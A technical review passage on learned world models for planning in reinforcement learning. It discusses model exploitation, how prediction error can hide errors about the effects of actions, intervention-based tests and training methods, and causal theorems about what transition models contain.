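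The planner then attempted whole tasks using the learned model. When it saw only the first image and imagined everything after that, five steps at a time, it succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the real outcome after each step raised this only to 30%. Extending the rollout to thirty steps gave 47% for the same amount of computation, so the benefit of a rollout that reached the goal outweighed the extra prediction error. The best result, 76%, came from giving the planner intermediate targets five steps apart, but these targets were taken from an expert's solution to the same task.

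Dyna largely avoids this problem because each update uses the learned value of the next state, which can be high even when the agent has to move away from the goal to get there. Sommer and Schilling tried a similar idea with latent planners in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). In one test, an agent had to go through a doorway to reach a point in another room, up to 100 steps away. The cross-entropy method succeeded 13% of the time when it scored plans by distance, and 73% of the time when it used a learned estimate of how many steps remained. The learned estimate made little difference with a second world model, and it worsened results on an arm-reaching task where distance already worked well.

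A planner can also avoid some of the risk by considering fewer actions. Alrasheed and colleagues started with a robot policy that chooses actions from images and written instructions. They had it propose eight options at a time and used a world model to pick one. With nearby targets supplied, success rose from 65% to 77%. In a smaller set of tasks, considering more than sixteen options did not improve results further. The planner could use the model to choose well only when the policy had proposed something useful, and success stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or movements.

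### Errors that affect decisions

A model's total prediction error is a poor predictor of how well a planner will perform with it. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal, then created models of it by adding controlled amounts of noise to a perfect one. Only six of the twelve variables that describe the state are relevant to the task. The irrelevant ones include the position of a wandering object.

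Two of these models had nearly identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. One had noise only on the irrelevant variables, and its planner reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with the perfect model. The other also had noise on the relevant variables, and its planner succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant variables.

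Which variables are relevant depends on the task. In a second version, a colour that had been decorative determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour, harmless in the first version, now lowered success to 82%. Errors on relevant variables also did more harm the further ahead the planner searched.

An error on a rare event can make a planner fail while barely changing the model's average error. One model was trained on random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key, and its average errors were small. But when the agent did pick up the key, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for the "carrying" variable instead of 1, which was too low for the door to open in any imagined plan. The agent wandered on the near side of the wall and never reached the goal.

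Wang and colleagues present their measure as only a partial test of a world model. Most of the 55 models had artificial noise, and among the seven that learned from data, neither kind of error ranked the models reliably. One model with the lowest error on relevant variables succeeded only 4% of the time because its predictions drifted during rollouts. The measure also requires knowing in advance which variables matter, and attempts to learn this from data failed.

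### Acting on the plan as an experiment

In Sutton's blocked maze, Dyna agents recovered from a wrong model because they acted on it and hit the barrier. Model exploitation can lead to the same kind of correction. A planner that prefers actions whose value the model overestimates will eventually take them, and the results become new training data where the model is wrong.

This remedy is partial, because it works only when the model's error leads the agent to try the misjudged action. If the model makes an action look worse than it is, as it did with the shortcut in Sutton's maze, the agent has no reason to try it. Likewise, the planner whose model missed the effect of the key had no reason to try the door. The experiments can also be expensive or dangerous, and a neural network usually needs many of them to correct an error that a table could correct after one.

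Sommer and Schilling found a clear case of a planner exploiting errors in its model. They trained a neural network to improve plans by passing them repeatedly through a fixed world model. In some of the failures on a task where a robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it, the gripper missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better planning with the same model could not have helped, because the plan was already excellent according to that model.

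Sommer and Schilling therefore ran the planner, added its real results to the model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. They did two rounds with each of two world models and kept the round that did better on validation tasks.

| World model | Round kept | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 1 | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM | 2 | 85.3% | 93.3% |

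The gains are larger than they look, because an arm that does nothing passes 56% of these tests. On a scale where doing nothing scores zero, the scores rose from 83.4 to 88.6 and from 66.6 to 84.8. False grasps became much less common with LeWorldModel, but retraining did not completely stop the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) ran Dyna's loop continuously on a much harder problem, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. The policy controlled one team, and the game's built-in program controlled the other. The policy trained only on imagined games lasting 1,400 time steps, whereas Dreamer-style agents typically imagine 15 to 20. Meanwhile, the newest versions of the policy played real games, and the world model trained on those games.

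The original world model predicted tower falls fairly well in the kind of games it had trained on, where 71% of the falls it predicted happened. To test the model on the final policy's games, Kieto collected 100 that none of the models had seen.

| World model | Predicted tower falls that really happened | Predicted falls for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.6% | 1.79 |
| After one round of retraining | 39.8% | 1.27 |
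| After continuous retraining | 51.8% | 1.16 |

The original model was therefore much worse, and too optimistic, in the situations the policy had moved to. Kieto also compared the effects of further training in the original and repaired models, starting from a policy that won 53% of its real games. Training in the original model lowered the win rate to 49.0%, while the same training in the repaired model raised it to 58.2%.

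The policy won 70.2% of its games with the full loop, but retraining the model was not enough on its own. In earlier runs, the policy repeatedly collapsed from about 30 wins in 60 real games to eight or fewer within four to six updates. It was learning to avoid fights, which worked better in the imagined games than in real ones. Reward in the imagined games was not a useful warning sign, since its correlation with real wins was only 0.23. Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for dying and holding the policy close to the version that had done best in real games.

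Even then, the policy won only from one side of the map. It lost every game from the other side, but so did the standard program when it played against itself. The project also used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so it does not show that training in the learned model reduced the need for real experience.

The repaired model still left out important parts of the game. It predicted only 17% as many stuns as occurred, and the policy seldom used stuns to set up kills. This could be the shortcut problem again, since a policy trained in the model gains nothing from a tactic that has no effect there. Kieto describes the link as plausible but still in need of a direct test, such as improving how the model predicts stuns and checking whether the policy starts to use them.

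### When imagined experience makes learning worse

The strongest evidence against Dyna-style training comes from *Stealing That Free Lunch*, which found that imagined experience helped in one set of control tasks but not in the DeepMind Control Suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil mainly tested MBPO. In several of the suite's tasks, it never improved on its initial random policy, although SAC learned those tasks with the same settings. A second Dyna-style method, built on a different model-free learner, failed in the same way. Compounding error cannot explain these failures, because the imagined rollouts were only one step long.

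Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then gave MBPO a perfect model by letting it use the simulator. It made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. This seems to be partly because networks can lose their ability to learn when they train too often on changing data. Periodically resetting the networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets still did better on most of them.

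They did not conclude that Dyna cannot work in this suite, where DreamerV3 performs very well. A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced much of the failure to two details of MBPO's model. The model learned to predict rewards and changes in the state together, without putting them on the same scale, so errors in the small rewards had little influence on its training. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were much higher. Since 95% of the training data was imagined, these low predictions outweighed the real rewards and drove the Q-values down.

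This is almost the reverse of model exploitation, because the model left out real rewards instead of predicting imaginary ones. The model also predicted the change in state rather than the next state itself, which made its predictions much less certain in these tasks.

Correcting either detail alone helped little. With both corrected, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, and still did well on the other set of tasks. Much of the original result was therefore evidence against one widely copied model design, but the test with a perfect model suggests that bad predictions were not the only problem.

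Many newer versions of MBPO try to protect the policy by discarding or penalising imagined transitions that the model is uncertain about. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of them on the humanoid task, and despite these safeguards, both failed until the same corrections were made to the model.

The two tasks that remained unsolved involve a one-legged hopping robot. Its contact sensor's readings jump between values, which the model's smooth probability distributions represent poorly. Without the sensor, the corrected MBPO matched SAC at making the robot stand, but not at making it hop.

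## Do neural world models predict the effects of actions correctly?

A world model usually learns from recorded transitions, and its training score measures how well it predicts what followed each recorded action. A planner uses the same model to compare actions that nobody took. A model can therefore score well in training and still be little help in choosing an action, even when the data contain no confounders and the planner barely exploits the model's errors.

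### How a small error can hide a useless model

Suppose a puck slides back and forth along a track, and a robot can nudge it. The puck's own motion typically carries it about 10 cm per step, and a nudge moves it another 1 cm left or right. In the recorded data, the robot chose the direction of each nudge at random with equal probability. A model that ignores the nudge and extrapolates the puck's motion is always wrong by 1 cm. Its average squared error is 1 cm², while the average squared movement is about 101 cm², so the model accounts for 99% of the variation in where the puck goes. But it predicts the same position after either nudge, so a planner that uses it will pick the better nudge only half the time.

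Another model predicts the effect of a nudge perfectly but always places the puck 3 cm too far to the right. Its squared error is nine times as large, but it is much better for planning.

| Model | Average squared error | Predicted difference between the nudges (really 2 cm) | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the nudge | 1 | 0 cm | Correct half the time |
| Places the puck 3 cm too far right | 9 | 2 cm | Correct unless the target is within 3 cm to the right of where the puck would drift |

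Learning about the nudge does lower the first model's training error, but only by removing the last 1% of the variation, and a network usually has bigger errors to fix first. If the robot had always nudged the puck in the direction it was already sliding, learning about the nudge might not lower the error at all, because the model could infer the nudge from the motion and reach zero error without using the action.

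*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that if the candidate actions lead to different outcomes, a predictor that ignores the action will make errors on action-specific questions, however well it is fitted. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that even if a predictor uses the action, an arbitrarily small error in its transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions that are nearly equally good.

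### Shared errors and errors about effects

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate the two mistakes in the puck example. For a set of actions from the same starting state, let zⱼ be the real outcome of action j, encoded as the model's internal list of numbers, and let pⱼ be the model's prediction. A bar marks the average over all the actions. Then

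average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the shared error, which is common to all the predictions. The second is the effect error, which is the error in the predicted differences between actions. The model that ignores the nudge has a shared error of 0 and an effect error of 1, while the other model has a shared error of 9 and an effect error of 0.

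Min and colleagues measured both error terms for four kinds of world model, including DINO-WM and DreamerV3, on four simulated tasks. They used 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate action sequences from each state. The shared error was clearly larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one term at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the effects ranked the candidates better than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error did not clearly produce better decisions in any of the 16 combinations.

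In a separate experiment with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks. Shared errors can matter because these planners score a plan by how far its predicted outcome is from a goal, so shifting every prediction the same way can change which one is closest. The second puck model has this problem when the target is in its 3 cm blind spot.

Squared error can also teach a model to underestimate effects. Let g be the size of the predicted effects relative to the real ones, and let c measure how well their directions agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none. The error, as a multiple of the error from predicting no effect, is

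1 + g² − 2gc

Suppose c = 0.5. Predicted effects of the right size (g = 1) then have an error of 1, the same as predicting no effect, and halving their size lowers the error to 0.75. If c = 0, predicting no effect gives the lowest error. Ordinary training therefore pushes a model that cannot predict the direction of an effect towards ignoring the action, and its error may fall only because its predicted effects have shrunk.

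Comparing prediction errors between models can be even more misleading, because each model's error is measured in its own internal representation. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps different images distinct, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success at planning fell on every task. The error fell because the representation had collapsed, which made the next state easy to predict.

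### How a matched-intervention test works

A matched-intervention test measures the effect of an action directly:

1. Save the complete state of a simulator, including velocities and the state of its random number generator.
2. Run the simulator forward from that state with one action, restore the state, and run it again with another action.
3. Give the model the same starting observation and have it predict the outcome of each action.
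4. Calculate the difference between the two real outcomes and the difference between the two predictions, and compare them.

For the puck, the real difference between the two runs is 2 cm, and the two models predict 0 cm and 2 cm. The puck's own motion is the same in both runs, so it cancels out. The experimenter has to restore the complete state because situations that look identical in a picture may differ in ways that affect the outcome, such as an object's speed.

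When the environment is partly random, the experimenter also needs to know how much two runs differ when nothing has changed. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict events in simulated worlds of competing civilisations. It continues each saved game twice without edits, once after a real change, such as to a civilisation's treasury, and once after a placebo edit that should have almost no effect. The benchmark scores the direction and size of the predicted change, and whether the model responds more to real edits than to placebos.

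*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a simpler check that runs two action sequences in the model and tests whether the predictions differ in a way that matters for the task. It notes that most benchmarks do not test even this. The check detects models that ignore actions, but a model that moved the puck left when the robot nudged it right would still pass, because the check does not compare predictions with real outcomes.

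### The intervention gap

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, began with TD-MPC2, a planner that searches a compressed model trained partly on rewards. Its developers have released versions in five sizes, which Vakalis tested on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The model predicted the result of a series of actions. Vakalis used simple readouts to recover physical quantities from the model's predicted internal state, then compared them with the quantities in the simulator after the same actions.

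Across the five sizes, agents tended to earn less reward when their models had larger errors on the physical quantities (rank correlation −0.90). Errors in predicting reward were small at every size, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest error on the physical quantities, and its performance collapsed. A developer who checked only the reward predictions would have had no warning. Because the results cover only five related models on one task, they show that this can happen, but not how often.

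Training on rewards did not ensure good physical predictions either. LeWorldModel, which learns from video and actions without rewards, had an error of about 0.38 on the same kind of test, compared with 0.84 for TD-MPC2.

LeWorldModel did far worse when Vakalis tested the effects of actions separately, in a three-stage audit. The first stage checks that a readout can recover the relevant quantity, here the speed of the robot's torso, from the model's encoding of real images. The second checks that the same readout can detect the effect of changing an action, using images of the real outcomes. The third tests the effects the model predicts, but only if both checks succeed, because otherwise a failure might mean only that the readout was poor.

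For each of 96 evaluation sets, Vakalis used three starting states and six changes to the robot's motor commands, and compared the results after five steps. In the table below, a perfect score is 1, a model that predicted no effect would score 0, and a negative score is worse than predicting no effect. In the Finger Spin task, a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. PreJEPA predicts in the feature space of DINOv2, the pretrained vision network that DINO-WM also uses.

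| Task and model | Effect read from the real outcome | Effect predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | About 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, all three versions of LeWorldModel did much worse than a model that predicted no effect. Torso speed was hard to measure with this readout even from real outcomes, as the low scores in the middle column show. But the same readout did much better on real outcomes than on the model's predictions, so this difficulty doesn't explain the failure.

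Vakalis found that LeWorldModel's predictions still depended on the action. The overall change it predicted agreed well in direction with the real one, with a cosine between 0.85 and 0.89. But the part of that change that represented torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed, and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. By the formula above, effects with c near 0 and g = 2.6 have an error almost eight times that of predicting no effect, close to the worst result in the table. The model would still have scored well on a general measure of how closely its predicted features matched the real ones.

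The other models failed less badly. PreJEPA predicted effects close to zero, as expected if training had favored predictions that avoid large errors. On Finger Spin, two of the three versions of LeWorldModel predicted a useful part of the effect. These versions differed only in their random starting point, so testing one version is not enough to judge an architecture. All 11 models in the table still predicted the outcomes significantly less well than the readout could recover them from real images.

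LeWorldModel could beat TD-MPC2 on the earlier measure and still fail badly on the audit because the earlier measure scores the whole predicted outcome, including what would have happened under any action, while the audit removes that shared part. A model that is good at predicting how a running robot will keep running can do well on the earlier measure without predicting what one change to the robot's motors would do.

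To find out where LeWorldModel loses the information that a planner needs, Min and colleagues also ranked the same candidate plans by distance to the goal twice, first using the model's predictions and then using its encodings of the real outcomes. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the rank correlation with the true distance rose from 0.46 with predictions to 0.98 with real outcomes. On PushT, it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. The model could therefore represent much of the relevant difference between outcomes but did not predict it. On a task where a robot moves a cube, neither ranking was informative, so better predictions alone would not have helped.

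A planner might avoid the worst errors if it could detect when its model was unreliable. A common method is to train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree. For PreJEPA, Vakalis found that disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well when actions came from a trained policy (rank correlation 0.68), but hardly at all when actions were random (0.03). Disagreement was more informative in a broader test of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, but the PreJEPA result suggests that it may miss errors when a planner considers unusual actions.

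### Training on the effects of actions

If ordinary training does little to make a model predict the effects of actions correctly, one remedy is to include those effects in the training score. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) does this directly. It saves the state of a simulator and runs it forward from that state twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. It then trains the model to predict both outcomes and the difference between them.

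The extra run also doubles the data, which could improve a model by itself. Resani and Shi therefore trained a control model on the same images, but not on the differences between the two runs. They started from a trained LeWorldModel and used 10,000 pairs from PushT. Training on the differences lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to the control.

That figure uses the model's internal numbers, and the results in physical units were less consistent. The action moved the block in half of the training pairs, but in only 6.5% of pairs with ordinary expert actions. When the block did move in this more natural set, the error in its predicted movement was 3% higher than the control's. When Resani and Shi trained on natural action sequences instead, the same error fell by 13.5%, so the model learned best about the kinds of intervention it had trained on.

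In CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, training a model from scratch on effects lowered effect error by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed. It also raised the error in predicted outcomes by just over 50%. Adding the effect training to an already trained model avoided this increase but lowered effect error by only 13%. The better predictions have not yet led to better planning. When Resani and Shi added this training to an existing planner, its success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

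Action-Consequence Alignment (ACA) works with ordinary recordings. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) take a recorded transition and look for a small change to the action that brings the model's prediction closer to the recorded outcome. In the puck example, the model might predict the recorded position best when given a slightly weaker nudge than the real one. A planner aiming for that position would then choose the weaker nudge and miss. ACA penalises the model when such altered actions produce predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, on average, than the real actions do.

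To check that the altered actions were worse, Wang, Gao and colleagues restored the simulator and carried them out. In all four environments, the results were on average some distance from the recorded outcome. Some of this is expected, because if a model has any error, adjusting the action can usually make its prediction fit the outcome slightly better. But the problem often persisted with larger changes to the action, which also led to results further from the recorded outcome.

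The researchers added ACA to LeWorldModel and to SMWM, which also learns to infer an action from the images before and after it. The table shows the percentage of planning tasks solved, with a stricter definition of success for tasks that random actions often solved.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With ACA | SMWM | With ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a doorway (strict) | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
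| Reacher | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| PushT | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Moving a cube (strict) | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

ACA improved every result, but some of the gains are small. Each figure comes from five runs that used different random numbers in the planner but the same trained model, so these runs do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. That variation could be large, since models with identical architectures differed a lot in Vakalis's audit. Wang, Gao and colleagues also tuned ACA's settings separately for each task.

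Real robots cannot return to a saved state, so *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses a different kind of experiment, called Action Effect Matching or AFFECT. The researchers add random noise to a robot's actions while it collects data, and record the noise. Nothing in the scene influenced the noise, so if the outcome varies with it, the noise must be the cause. This is the logic of a randomised trial, and it works even if the robot's ordinary actions are confounded.

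AFFECT measures how strongly features of the video vary with the noise, and compares this between real recordings and the model's generated videos. Suppose a cube moves 2 cm for each extra centimetre of push in the recordings, but only 0.5 cm in the generated videos. The penalty is then proportional to (2 − 0.5)². If the generated cube moved in the wrong direction, the penalty would be larger. The comparison is an average over many scenes, so a model could make the effect too large in some and too small in others without a penalty.

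The researchers tested AFFECT by running robot policies inside the world model and comparing their success rates with those on the real robot. With DreamDojo on a single-armed robot, training with AFFECT raised the correlation between the two rates from 0.47 to 0.79. The correlation also rose in the other five combinations of model and robot, though each was based on only a few policies and tasks. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded 46.7% of the time when it chose at random among suggested actions, 60.0% when it chose with DreamDojo, and 68.3% when it chose with DreamDojo trained using AFFECT. On a real two-armed robot, AFFECT raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points over ordinary DreamDojo.

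The comparison models trained on the same noisy data, so the gains did not come from the data alone. The researchers also ran a placebo version that paired each video with noise from a different episode. This made the generated videos worse than with no extra training, which suggests that the gains came from the real link between noise and outcome.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that most of a video is background, so errors there dominate training. Their method, *CAER*, which needs neither a simulator nor added noise, runs the model with and without the action at each training step and gives more weight to the parts of the video where the two predictions differ.

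Fang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the same data, and the overall benchmark score rose in all four settings. It rose from 57.7 to 61.8 on the simulated LIBERO robot tasks and from 62.4 to 63.1 on the RoboTwin tasks. These scores mostly reflect the quality and consistency of the videos. The score for trajectory accuracy rose on LIBERO but fell on RoboTwin. Fang and colleagues did not test planning.

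CAER also depends on what the model has already learned. If the model wrongly ignores an action's effect on an object, removing the action doesn't change the model's prediction for that object, so the object gets less weight when it should get more. Fang and colleagues limit this problem by weighting everything equally in a tenth of the training examples. They also say that their measure is not an intervention in Pearl's sense, partly because both predictions start from a noisy version of the real future.

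| Method | What it compares in training | Does training need a resettable simulator? | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-JEPA | Two real outcomes from one saved state | Yes | About the same |
| ACA | The recorded action and similar ones | No, but its diagnostic test and its method for collecting extra data do | Better in four simulated environments |
| AFFECT | Responses to added noise in real and generated videos | No, but someone must be able to add noise to the robot's actions | Better in simulation and on a real robot |
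| CAER | The model's predictions with and without the action | No | Not tested |

Predicting the effects of actions more accurately does not guarantee better plans. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor with six different objectives on four tasks, in 72 training runs. Some objectives made the predicted effects more accurate, most clearly on the Reacher task. The team tested three of the six objectives in full planning but could not confirm that any of them improved on ordinary training of the same length.

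### Why realistic video is a poor guide

Developers often judge video models by how realistic their output looks. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps identify models that are good for planning. Their planner generates a video for each candidate action and favours the actions whose videos end closest to the goal. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 on average for a random one.

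In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table, one study scored each predicted video on how closely it matched the real one, pixel by pixel. For decisions made with the same model, this score was almost unrelated to regret. Across all the models, the decisions with the best 22% of videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Using video quality to choose which decisions to trust was therefore worse than choosing at random.

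The same was true when the researchers compared whole models. On a standard measure of video realism, where lower is better, ordinary training scored 22 and CURE, the researchers' own method, scored 80. But the ordinarily trained model had 3.1 times as much regret. The realism score came from videos of recorded actions, so, like the training score, it didn't measure how well a model predicts the effects of other actions.

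It mattered much more whether the training data included the actions the planner needed. Kim and colleagues controlled this by having the recorded robot take a default action most of the time. The table gives the average regret over four settings, three simulated and one with real robot video.

| Share of recorded clips with other actions | Regret with ordinary training | Regret with CURE |
|---|---|---|
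| 25% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.39 |

When the data covered the actions poorly, considering more candidate actions did not help, because the model was wrong about them in a consistent way. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced regret on the simulated table from 0.73 to 0.29. CURE decides when to collect such data by calculating a certificate for each decision. The certificate is the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over an alternative, minus a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error and with how poorly the data cover the actions being compared. Decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, versus 0.38 for the others.

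A world model can become more realistic and predict the effects of actions more accurately at the same time. AFFECT usually improved both, and its improved version of DreamDojo scored better for realism on the single-armed robot.

### Where models pass, and what remains untested

Some of these models predict effects well enough to be useful. When a quarter of the recorded clips included other actions, every model that Kim and colleagues tested on the simulated table had a regret near zero. In the ACA experiments, LeWorldModel solved 81% of the PushT tasks, compared with 3% for random actions. It could not have done this without learning something about the effects of pushing. A planner can work with inaccurate predictions as long as it ranks the actions correctly, and replanning gives it a chance to recover from mistakes.

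This is also why Vakalis's audit cannot show that a planner will fail. It covers two tasks, with one physical quantity in each and predictions only five steps ahead, and it did not measure whether better scores lead to more reward. It also leaves some important models unjudged, because Vakalis could not find a suitable readout for all the TD-MPC2 models and tested how DreamerV3 represents the current state but not how it predicts the effects of actions.

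Most of the other evidence also comes from simulated robots and fairly small models. Kim and colleagues mainly used a video model with 28 million parameters, although their certificate still separated good decisions from bad ones when they used a pretrained model with 2 billion. In their tests on real robot video, they could not try the actions the robot had not taken, so they used another model to estimate the results.

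*WorldOracle* (2026) compares predicted videos with real recordings of robots and human hands carrying out the same actions. It checks whether the robot and the objects follow the right paths, and how accurate the video is where they interact. Comparing two actions from the same starting state is harder outside a simulator. An experimenter can put a cup back in nearly the same place, but small differences in its position can change the outcome as much as the action does, so measuring an action's effect reliably takes many trials.

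## How much of the world's causal structure does a transition model contain?

A world model that passes every matched-intervention test correctly predicts the result of each of the agent's actions in every state. Its P(s′|s,a) equals P(s′|s,do(a)), which is all a planner needs to compare its own actions. But the planner may still be unable to predict what would happen if someone else changed part of the world, because different causal graphs can produce the same transition probabilities.

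### Two machines with the same transition table

A robot works with a machine that has a button, a lamp and a motor. Each time the robot presses the button, the lamp and motor are either both on or both off until the next press, with equal probability. Let X be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and define Y the same way for the motor. A press then leads to (X,Y) = (1,1) or (0,0), each with probability 1/2.

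Perhaps the button sometimes lights the lamp, and a light sensor then starts the motor, so X causes Y. Or perhaps the button sometimes starts the motor, which powers the lamp, so Y causes X. The joint probability after a press is P(X) × P(Y|X) in the first machine and P(Y) × P(X|Y) in the second. Both products are 1/2 for (1,1), 1/2 for (0,0) and 0 otherwise, so the machines have the same transition table and every plan has the same value in both. Suppose the robot can lift a load with the motor or by hand, with a reward of −1 for each press and −5 for lifting by hand. In either machine, it should press until the motor runs, for an average total reward of −2.

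Now someone removes the bulb. This is the intervention do(X=0), which deletes the factor for X. In the first machine this leaves P(Y|X=0), so the motor never runs and the robot should lift the load by hand. In the second it leaves P(Y), so the motor still runs half the time and the robot should keep pressing. The robot cannot tell from its table which machine it has. A hidden switch could also control both parts.

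| How the machine works | Normal press | Press with the bulb removed | Press with the motor jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's light starts the motor | Both on or both off | Motor never runs | Lamp lights half the time |
| The motor powers the lamp | Both on or both off | Motor runs half the time | Lamp never lights |
| A hidden switch controls both | Both on or both off | Motor runs half the time | Lamp lights half the time |

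More data from normal presses would not help. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that almost every transition function over two such variables is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction.

A transition model covers some interventions besides the agent's usual actions. Moving an object between two steps only changes the agent's state, and the model can predict what happens next if it has learned about the new state. If the robot could hold the lamp off while pressing the button, this would be another action with its own entries in the table, and those entries would differ between the machines. A shorter time step might also help tell the machines apart, by showing whether the lamp or the motor comes on first. The table lacks the effects of changes that the agent cannot make itself and that either act within a step or alter the rules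 for later steps.

### What an agent must know to adapt

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This result is more informative than Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. The 1970 theorem establishes much less than that, and a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy it.

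The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, and swapping its 0s and 1s. They also include random mixtures, such as removing the bulb with probability 0.3 and jamming the motor otherwise. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice afterwards. Adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

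Richens and Everitt measure success by regret, which is how far the average reward of the agent's policy falls below that of the best possible policy. If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its choices determine the complete causal graph of the variables that affect its reward, directly or indirectly, along with all their probabilities. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak arrows may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can calculate a good policy for any of these changes.

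Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases lead to symptoms.

### Reading a causal graph from choices

The proof is a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a player guesses whether the machine's motor is running after a press and earns 1 for a correct guess. The player can't see the lamp or the motor, but knows about any intervention. We want to use the guesses to find out whether the lamp affects the motor.

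Let p be the probability that the motor is off when someone has removed the bulb. Asking the player to guess in this situation reveals only which outcome is more likely. So we mix it with a situation where the answer is known. With probability q someone removes the bulb, and with probability 1 − q someone forces the motor to run. A guess of "off" is correct with probability pq, and a guess of "on" with probability 1 − pq. When q is small, the player should guess "on". As q increases, the two guesses become equally good at

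q = 1/(2p)

If the lamp starts the motor, then p = 1 and the player switches to "off" at q = 1/2. If the motor powers the lamp, then p = 1/2 and "on" remains the better guess until q = 1. The switching point therefore determines p. Repeating the procedure with the lamp forced on gives the corresponding probability, and if the two probabilities differ, the lamp affects the motor.

With more variables, the procedure tests one possible arrow while holding all the other variables fixed. It begins with the variables that directly affect the reward and works backwards to their causes. Exceptions require a precise coincidence. For instance, if one variable changes how widely another varies but not its average, the best choice may never depend on the first. Richens and Everitt therefore state the theorem for "almost all" environments.

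They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments much like this game, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables. They showed that it could recover the causal graph and the probabilities from the agent's policies, and examined how its errors depended on the agent's regret.

The theorem requires the agent to respond well to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. This condition is demanding, and a complete list of such responses already contains a great deal of causal information. Surprisingly, one kind of decision and one reward are enough to recover the rest. An agent that has to adapt to only a few changes may need much less causal information. If the motor jams, for example, the robot should lift the load by hand in either machine, so it doesn't need to know which one it has.

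The theorem also implies a limit on what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt note that a learner that must adapt to such changes has a hidden causal discovery problem to solve. If the training data fit both directions of an arrow, no learning algorithm can guarantee good choices after a change that makes the direction matter. A robot trained only on the intact machine could still guess correctly what to do without the bulb, but it would need other information, such as general knowledge about lamps and motors.

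### When decisions change the world

The player's guess has no effect on the machine. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that the decision may affect the reward, but not by changing anything else in the environment. This suits tasks such as labelling images, but it excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, where actions matter largely because they change the next state. The 2024 theorem therefore doesn't cover Dyna in a maze. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that others could remove it.

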